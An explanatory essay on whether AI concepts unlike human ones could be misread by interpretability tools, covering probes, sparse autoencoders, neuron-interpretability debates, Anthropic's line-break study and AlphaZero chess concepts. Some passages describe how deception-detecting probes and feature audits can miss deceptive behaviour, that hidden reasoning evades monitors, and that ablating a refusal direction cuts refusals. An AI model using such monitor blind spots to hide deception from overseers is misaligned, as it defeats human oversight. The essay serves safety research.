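# Whether AI representations unlike human concepts could escape interpretability tools by being misunderstood

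## The argument, the reply and what would count as evidence

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the work concerns neural networks, particularly the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers decide how such a network learns but not what it learns, and training leaves them with billions of unlabelled numbers. A system that behaves well in tests may behave badly afterwards, so researchers also want to examine the internal states that produce its behaviour.

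*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines interpreting an AI system as explaining "what the system is doing in human-understandable terms". This definition assumes that human terms are adequate. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. If that premise is right, an interpretability tool (any method that turns a model's internal states into output for people to read) may present an unfamiliar concept as a familiar one, and its users may overlook something dangerous. Researchers disagree about whether this is a real gap in the method or only means that interpretation takes more work.

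### Basic terms

A language model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each piece, called an activation. An activation is like a nurse's record of a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure, but without the column headings.

A representation is a pattern in a model's activations that tracks something and that the model uses in later computation. Similarly, the metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, and the bend switches off the heating. A crack in the wall that widens every winter also tracks the temperature, but it would not count as a representation in this sense because the heating does not depend on it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* likewise reserves the word "representation" for something more than "any internal pattern of activity".

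A single number in an activation seldom corresponds to a single concept, so tools break activations into other components, called features. A feature is often a direction in the space of possible activations. A map with coordinates only for north and east can still be used to measure how far someone has walked north-east, because that distance combines the two coordinates. The same operation on an activation, called a projection, gives a number for how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. It reserves the word "feature" for components that match a concept people can interpret, but the word is also used more widely for any component a tool finds, which can include unfamiliar ones.

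A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one concept. They collect activations from examples with and without the concept, label both groups, and fit a formula that separates them. The resulting probe does not detect other concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that probes require labels, so somebody must have thought of the concept beforehand.

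Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels at the start. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. A cook who tastes a stew and writes down beef, onion and thyme, out of a pantry of a thousand ingredients, does something comparable. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, z is the list of feature strengths, D is the decoder that rebuilds the activation from them, and λ sets the penalty for using features. The first term favours accurate rebuilding and the second favours short lists. Neither term gives a dictionary entry a name. For that, researchers or a language model look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and infer a label from what those texts have in common.

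Steering adds a pattern to a model's activations, and ablation removes one. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Arditi and colleagues applied both techniques to a direction associated with refusal. Removing the direction substantially reduced the model's refusals, and adding it increased them. Such an experiment shows that the model uses the pattern, but it doesn't show what the pattern means. Researchers may therefore be able to locate and manipulate a representation long before they can say what it represents.

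### Two places to go wrong

Interpretation has two steps. A tool converts activations into output, such as a score, a list of features or a paragraph of text, and then a person reads the output and forms a belief about the model. Misunderstanding can occur at either step, just as a fracture can be missed because the scanner blurs it or because a doctor overlooks it in a sharp image.

Barez and colleagues warn that the tool itself may fail, because an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without capturing the computation that produced them. Its features may also respond unreliably to inputs unlike those in its training data. Such failures are often silent, with no error message when a steering vector stops working and no warning from a monitor when the feature it depends on stops tracking its concept.

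The survey gives a hypothetical example of human error. A safety team fine-tunes a model, inspects the thousand SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless-sounding description can still influence deceptive behaviour, so the team has read its list correctly but concluded too much from it. Human error is not always easy to separate from tool error. If a language model wrote the misleading description, the first error was the tool's, and the people who relied on the description without testing it made a second.

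### Four degrees of distance

The phrase "unlike human concepts" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

A representation may be awkward to put into words but still translatable. For example, the German word *Feierabend* means the free part of the day that begins when work stops. English has no single word for this, but English speakers can describe it in a sentence because they already have all the concepts they need.

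One unit may carry several meanings, each of which may be ordinary. Some dashboards use the same warning light for low oil and an open door, and a driver who looks for what the two have in common will misunderstand the light. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and influences the behaviour that goes with each. According to one hypothesis, superposition, this happens because networks encode more features than their activations have dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

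A concept may be unknown but learnable. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger. A data-mining system analyses medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic, and picks out a crucial factor. The factor might be a disease that no one has detected before, or a cause that fits none of the existing categories, in which case people would have to learn the new category from examples. They call this route integration, and they warn against a superficial imitation of it. Anyone can define "gloobish" as whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes, but they would then have a word for the category without understanding it.

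Finally, a representation may be inexpressible, meaning that no explanation would let humans understand it. As an example, Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. Its projections become less and less natural, its geometry stops being Euclidean, and it merges spatial, temporal and political relations, until people can no longer recognise the results as maps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "alien" for concepts that are effectively untranslatable, and describes the field as resting on a conjecture that few or none of these are vital to what models do. Pierucci and colleagues propose to look for representations with no adequate human counterpart. The broader sense of "alien" is more useful here. It covers any representation that does not closely match an ordinary human concept, whether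 or not people could translate it with effort.

The argument about misunderstanding depends on how much effort translation takes. It therefore applies to representations that are awkward but translatable and to those that are unknown but learnable. It does not apply to inexpressible representations, which no amount of effort could translate. Polysemantic neurons also take more effort to interpret, and a reader may easily mistake a mix of ordinary meanings for one strange meaning, but their content need not be alien.

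### The premises and the answer to them

The argument runs as follows.

1. A capable model uses some representations that match no ordinary human concept closely.
2. Translating one of these costs more than translating a familiar one, because the output is longer or more awkward, or because the reader has to learn something new.
3. Faced with that cost, a tool or its reader will sometimes settle for a simpler description that is wrong, or will pass the representation over.
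4. Some of the representations that people misunderstand in this way matter for safety.

If all four hold, people can miss something important even though their tools had access to it.

*Circumventing interpretability* (Sharkey, 2022) states both the argument and the reply, which is directed at premise 3. The reply is that premise 1 applies widely, because most of what a model represents is probably somewhat unlike human concepts. Any tool that gives correct results about the model must therefore already handle unfamiliar representations, so unfamiliarity alone is no reason to expect it to fail. Premise 2 still holds, but its effect is that the tool's output is long or awkward to read.

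Opinions on premise 1 differ widely. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the most extreme version. Yudkowsky considers it very likely that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, contains "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking", even for someone who could see past the raw numbers. The essay offers no measurements to support this. If it were true of most of a model's contents, there would be no working interpretability tools for the reply to start from.

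Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is more hopeful. It gives Hubinger's understanding of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Olah had noticed that stronger image-recognition networks tended to have clearer concepts than weaker ones. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than AlexNet. He suggested that weaker networks lack the capacity to represent the proper concept, so they represent a confused one instead. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until about human-level performance, after which they would be "still crisp but now quite alien". He also thought that researchers could in principle turn a network into faithful code that people could understand, though it might be as long as the entire Linux kernel. Someone would still have to read that code to understand the network.

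The strength of the reply depends on what counts as a tool working. If a probe detects dishonesty in 99 of 100 labelled examples, that is evidence about one human concept and little evidence about anything else. A tool that does well on average may still do worst on the strangest representations, which have little effect on the average if they are rare. Success with mildly unfamiliar material may not carry over to very unfamiliar material, just as a translator who manages well with German may get nowhere with an undeciphered script. The reply is most convincing when a tool has succeeded on representations that nobody specified in advance and someone has checked the results with a second method.

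### Unfamiliar concepts as a point of failure

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the question from the standpoint of designing safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Del Rivo first observes that the goals of such a system depend on its model of the world. A machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips must have some concept of a paperclip, and people who want to predict what the machine will do need to know what that concept covers. A system whose concepts came from exotic physics would be as hard for us to understand as a modern physicist with a crate of electronics would be for people in the year 500.

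Even if the system could explain itself, alien concepts would add "an extra point of failure" to a safety setup, because people would find it harder to catch a false or misleading explanation. Inspecting the internal states directly would not remove the difficulty, since strange reasoning is also easier to hide. If a monitor and its reader each succeed 90% of the time, independently of each other, both succeed 81% of the time. Adding an independent translation step with the same success rate lowers that to about 73%.

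Del Rivo gives three reasons to expect alien concepts. First, there are many ways to divide up the world, and the human way depends partly on human needs and human brains. Second, another way may be more useful for a given task. Third, the world's true structure may be far from human ideas of it, so a system may move away from those ideas as it models the world more accurately. However, Del Rivo also notes that new concepts take computing power to develop and may take a lot of it to use, although a good concept can also greatly reduce the computing power needed to solve hard problems.

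In the essay, del Rivo argues that alien concepts are more likely in some domains than in others. For perceptual concepts such as dogs and tables, del Rivo doubts that an advanced system would find anything better than the features people already use. Alien concepts are very likely in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts. They also seem likely in specialised domains, where concepts arise for a particular purpose, as the concept of a pawn arose for chess. This is reasoning about future systems, without experiments. If it is right, it weakens the reply, because a tool's success with dogs and tables doesn't show that it would work on the concepts most likely to be misunderstood.

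### A worked example

A small calculation shows how such a misunderstanding could arise and what it would take to avoid it. Suppose a model has its own category, roughly a polite lie told to get out of a conversation, and represents it as an arrow of length 1 in the space of activations. Suppose also that the human concepts of deceit, politeness and haste correspond to arrows of length 1 at right angles to one another. The overlap between two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The model's category has an overlap of 0.5 with deceit, 0.6 with politeness and 0.4 with haste.

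Suppose a safety team sets a deceit probe to trigger an alarm at 0.7. When only the model's category is active, at strength 1, the probe returns 0.5 and the alarm doesn't go off. Probes for politeness and haste with the same threshold wouldn't trigger an alarm either. The team could lower the threshold to 0.45, but then many other activations that overlap only modestly with deceit would also trigger the alarm.

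Because the three human concepts are mutually perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem applies, and the squares of the overlaps add up as shares of the category's squared length:

0.5² + 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.77

"Deceit" on its own captures 25 per cent, "polite deceit" captures 61 per cent, and "polite deceit in a hurry" captures 77 per cent, so the translation improves as it gets longer. Capturing the remaining 23 per cent would take still more concepts, or a new word for the category itself. Cappelen and Dever call this sort of partial success "bridging". A verbal description of a painting, for example, inevitably leaves out some of what the painting shows, but it conveys some of it and is still a kind of communication.

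The probe's reading of 0.5 in this example is accurate, but anyone who concludes that nothing deceitful is going on because the alarm did not go off is mistaken. A tool that printed only the nearest single concept, by contrast, would report "politeness" and mislead even a careful reader.

In real models, concept directions are often not perpendicular, so their shares cannot simply be summed. An activation also usually contains many things at once, and the category would set off the alarm if it were strong enough. At strength 2, the probe would return 1.0. Squared length also does not measure importance. The missing 23 per cent might be irrelevant to what the model does next or might drive it, and only an experiment such as ablation could show which.

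### Questions for each case

Evidence on this dispute comes from particular models and particular tools, and four questions make the cases comparable.

A tool has probably detected a representation if the signal recurs on new inputs and the model's behaviour changes when researchers steer or ablate the pattern. If the tool finds nothing, the reason matters. A sparse autoencoder with too small a dictionary will miss familiar concepts as well as alien ones, so that kind of miss supports neither side.

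A label's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct. A stronger test is whether people can use the label to predict things that played no part in choosing it, such as which new texts will activate the feature. A case supports the argument if the label was wrong because the content was unfamiliar, and the error hid something that mattered. It supports the reply if the same tool produced an accurate description that was merely long or clumsy.

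The evidence should include how much a correct reading required in words, computing time, hours of work or specialist training. If the reply is right, these requirements will be manageable. But premise 3 would hold again if they rose steeply with the strangeness of the representation, since readers with limited time would again have a reason to settle for less than the correct reading.

If there was a misreading, it also matters whether the tool's output was wrong or a person misunderstood it. A better tool can correct the first kind of error. The second may persist even with a perfect tool, if nobody has the time or background to understand its accurate output.

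## Ordinary content in an unfamiliar form: mixed neurons and a character counter

A representation can look alien because its content is strange, or because researchers have divided it into the wrong units. A page of a novel cut into vertical strips would be hard to read even if the story were simple. Neurons that respond to unrelated objects puzzled researchers for years, and recent work suggests that most of them are less strange than they looked. How a language model tracks its position in a line of text is also much easier to understand in one set of units than in another.

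### The neuron for cats and cars

In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah and colleagues (2017) started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step until it activated a chosen neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 as strongly as possible. Many neurons gave pictures with an obvious subject, but one gave a mixture of animal faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these things had something in common and concluded that the neuron responded to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, "not some subtle shared feature".

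In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explored superposition as an explanation for mixed neurons. On this account, a network can store several concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together.

In one arrangement, their toy networks store five features in two dimensions, as five arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring arrow gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The network subtracts a constant to remove the 0.31 and sets negative readings to zero, which leaves a signal only for the active feature. Errors arise when two features are active at once, but if each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, any given pair coincides in only one input in 10,000.

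If superposition explains the cat and car neuron, the combination is more or less accidental, and studying it would reveal little about how the network classifies images. Early measurements on language models were also discouraging. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn their own units.

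### A second look at neurons

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that he and others misread the original evidence. He makes this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026. According to the news story *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. *Zoom In* ruled out just this kind of shared feature. It is easy to find a common element after the fact, and a V shape is not an obvious part of a cat's leg. The V-shape account would be more convincing if it predicted which new images activate the neuron.

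The essay's experiments on InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the network's original last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had many neurons that mixed them.

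For language models, part of the answer lies in how their neurons work. In many current models, a neuron computes its activation *a* from an input *x* by multiplying two readings:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and roughly equals its input for large positive ones, so the reading g·x acts as a gate. The other reading, u·x, can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the running total that later layers use, so a positive activation moves the total along *w* and a negative one moves it the opposite way. Anyone who pools the texts that produce positive and negative activations will probably think the neuron does two unrelated things. Cammarata treats the two signs separately and calls them poles.

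In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it only looked at the preceding text.

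Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining mixtures arise as neurons come to detect more things during training, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary. Unlike superposition, this account implies that researchers can trace how each odd combination formed by examining the model at different points in its training.

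### What neurons add to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a pattern makes a model more likely to say, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

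One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

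The 1% figure is good evidence that neurons don't constantly mix concepts, but weaker evidence that nothing alien is present. A neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without ever adding two at once. The Jacobian lens also gives its results in words, so it is best at finding contributions that words can express, and a contribution that words can't express well might not look like a concept at all.

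Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test Goodfire's position. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many groups of neurons. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later components use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others.

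They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "ships" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (the short pieces into which models split text). Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They report a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, perhaps because the two words share an ending.

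### Objections to the new picture

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* recounts. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because people could know what nearly every part of a model means without understanding what the parts do together.

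A 2025 paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found contrary evidence when it compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. This result may not carry over to modern language models, because AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and, as Olah had noticed, its concepts are less clear. But it shows that neurons are not always the best units.

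*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) presents the most detailed challenge. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the text before it reaches them. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this effect in Goodfire's model or tested the 90% estimate.

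At ten words per neuron, describing every neuron the largest Gemma model needs for one token would take nearly three million words, even if every description were correct and contained only ordinary concepts. Narrow questions require far fewer descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. That helps a researcher who already knows what to ask, but the argument about misunderstanding mostly concerns things nobody thought to ask about.

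### How a language model keeps its place in a line

A better unit of analysis can also be a larger one. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as an old plain-text email. Because the model receives only a sequence of tokens and can't see the right-hand margin as a person can, it has to work out how long the current line is, how long lines usually are in this document, and whether the next word will fit.

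The process has roughly five steps.

1. The model's initial representation of each token includes the token's length in characters. In the first layers, attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. The result is a position on a curve in activation space. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that neighbouring counts lie next to each other along this curve. Six dimensions capture about 95% of its variation.
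3. At each earlier line break, the model has a similar record of how long the finished line was. These records give the line width.
4. Other attention heads compare the current count with the line width and estimate how many characters remain.
5. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities vary in roughly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

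A mathematical surface or curve of this sort is called a manifold, hence the paper's title. A curve that winds through six dimensions is a compromise between two other ways to store the count. Along a short straight line, 150 counts would be hard to tell apart, and giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions.

The comparison in step 4 is easier to follow on a circle. Suppose each character moves a point 2 degrees around, so that 150 characters take up 300 degrees. Let *n* be the current count and *w* the line width, and let a head rotate one of the two points by an amount that corresponds to *k* characters. The match between them is then

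cos(2° × (w − n − k))

and it is strongest when exactly *k* characters remain. With k = 0 and five characters to go, the match is cos 10° ≈ 0.98. A line that had overrun by five characters would give the same value, so this head alone can't tell the two apart. A second head with k = 20 gives cos 30° ≈ 0.87 when five characters remain and cos 50° ≈ 0.64 when the line has overrun by five. Together the two heads settle the matter. Claude's heads do something similar on a more complicated curve, with several heads that each respond most strongly at a different distance from the margin.

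### What the features showed and what they left out

Gurnee and colleagues also used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the activations into separate features. They found a family of features that each respond to one stretch of the line and overlap with their neighbours. The stretches get wider as the character count rises. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

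Each of these features has an accurate, ordinary description, such as "around the fortieth character of the line". The features also helped with discovery, because the tool could find them without anyone first labeling character counts. But a list of them does not show that they are all samples of one continuous quantity, and it makes the comparison with the line width look very complicated. If there were ten features for the count and ten for the width, a reader would have 100 pairs to consider, while on the curve the same comparison is a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

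The curve could be a by-product that the model never uses, so the researchers intervened on it. When they ablated the six dimensions that contain the curve, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its other predictions hardly changed. They also moved the activation to the curve position for a different count, and the probability of a line break shifted accordingly.

Researchers created the equivalent of an optical illusion for the model by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose. These characters mark locations in listings of changes to computer code, and they drew some attention heads away from the previous line break. This disrupted the character count and made the model worse at predicting the line break.

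Explaining the curve required no new theory of what models represent. Anthropic researchers had already discussed multidimensional features in 2024, and expected that most interpretability work could "adapt with little change" if such features existed. The character counter supports that expectation, at least for a quantity as simple as a character count.

### How much of the strangeness came from the units

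In the character counter, nearly all of it did. The feature labels were correct, and ordering them along a curve made the mechanism much easier to understand. The less suitable units made the description longer, as the reply to the argument predicts.

The evidence from the neurons is more mixed. Some neurons looked incoherent because researchers pooled positive and negative activations or used tools that ignored the next word, and better methods have corrected these faults. But the last layer of the original InceptionV1 really was hard to interpret, and it became clear only after a change to the network, which researchers auditing a finished model may not be able to make. The episode also lends some support to the argument about misunderstanding, because capable people looked at the same neurons for years and, if Cammarata is right, drew the wrong conclusion. They knew they were confused,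 though, and a plausible but misleading label would have been more dangerous.

Two successes are weak evidence about all the other cases. If only half of such puzzles had a familiar solution, two chosen at random would both have one a quarter of the time. These two were not chosen at random, since researchers are more likely to publish a puzzle they have solved. The number of unexplained cases is also large. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind Cammarata studied, and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles are not yet understood, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000. Most may be harmless or explainable with a better tool, but an average success rate can't show whether any of them matter for safety.

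The character counter was also an unusually favourable case for interpretation. Anyone can count the characters in a line, so the researchers could label every point on the curve with its correct value and see the order at once. They would have no correct values to check against for a concept that people do not already have.

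## Chess concepts that grandmasters did not know

Chess partly gets around the lack of correct values, because a strong engine can supply the best move, and a player who has grasped an unfamiliar concept should find that move more often. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used this approach to look for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, and to teach some of them to four of the world's best chess players.

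### Why AlphaZero

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a randomly initialised neural network, and improved by playing against itself. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win.

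AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it must have learned on its own any concept it shares with people. People have studied chess for centuries and have left a good record of their concepts. Since AlphaZero plays far better than any person, some of what it has learned may be missing from that record.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts and could read many of them from the network. The piece values they derived from AlphaZero's evaluations were also close to the ones beginners learn. But the probes' accuracy typically rose in the early layers and then levelled off or fell. The researchers also looked for patterns without using human labels, and they could not explain most of those they found in later layers.

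A chess model's departures from human practice do not always reflect superior knowledge. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability of 86–89%. Someone who studied only one run might have mistaken a preference that arose by chance during training for new chess knowledge.

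### How the researchers found candidate concepts

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in activation space. They wanted concepts that motivate a plan of several moves, so they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. For each candidate, they solved the following problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

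Here v is the direction, z⁺ₜ is the activation after t steps of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high along v as the rejected line at every step. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the entries in v, favours directions that use few of the network's activation values. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

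Suppose activations had only two numbers. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher for the preferred line at both steps, so it qualifies. The direction (0, 1) picks out the second number and fails at the second step, where the preferred line has 2 and the rejected line has 3. A real layer can have over 16,000 numbers, and a great many directions would qualify if there were only one pair of lines. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

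The researchers focused on two late layers, 19 and 23, where positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more independent dimensions than positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the numbers of dimensions were 8,269 and 7,857. They also selected positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had presumably learned something relevant late in training.

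Most candidates did not survive the two filters that followed.

The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

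For the novelty filter, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept's direction from patterns in human games and then in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

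"Novel" here means only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games when AlphaZero's own network represents both. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use might also count as novel.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts that no other participant received, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. Each puzzle was a position that fitted the concept, and AlphaZero's move counted as the correct answer. In the first phase, the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never showed the grandmasters a name or description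 for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The paper lists the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the scores show 9.

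Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average would give a standard error of at least 0.3 if the changes were whole numbers of puzzles. A cruder check ignores the ties. If the teaching had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be gains between 5% and 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but luck could still explain it.

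The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers also trained the student networks on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster spent the second phase studying random AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have improved because the puzzles in the third phase were easier, or because they learned only that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The study supports the claim that elite players can get better at finding AlphaZero's moves after a few examples, but it gives weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

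### What the bishop gained by retreating

In one of the published positions, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move, while AlphaZero moves it to g5. Black then pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The only lasting difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. The players exchange pieces in the centre until White's queen stands on d4. Black's knight then moves to g4, which opens a line for a black bishop to attack the queen. White takes the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes Black's bishop.

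White has given up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. This would normally be a bad trade, but White stands better here because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. White would be losing without that pawn. There is no immediate win, and White continues developing pieces.

Every step of this makes sense in ordinary chess terms, since players know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. The unfamiliar part is the judgement that a small weakness justifies such a large sacrifice for a long-term advantage.

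### Whether anyone could state the concept

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different: White makes a quiet queen move to prepare for sacrificing, many moves later, a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that what the two positions have in common may not be immediately clear. They write that the concept seems to "exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses" for strategic and preventive purposes, a description that would fit many good plans in chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, so he or she may have learned something from the examples that the description leaves out.

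The researchers described another concept more cautiously, as "roughly" one of dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, and they warn that labels tend to oversimplify. The method produces no written description, so as a partial substitute they linked the discovered concepts to known ones in a graph. The concept behind the bishop move was related to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. These links are a bridge of the kind Cappelen and Dever describe, and they too convey only part of the content.

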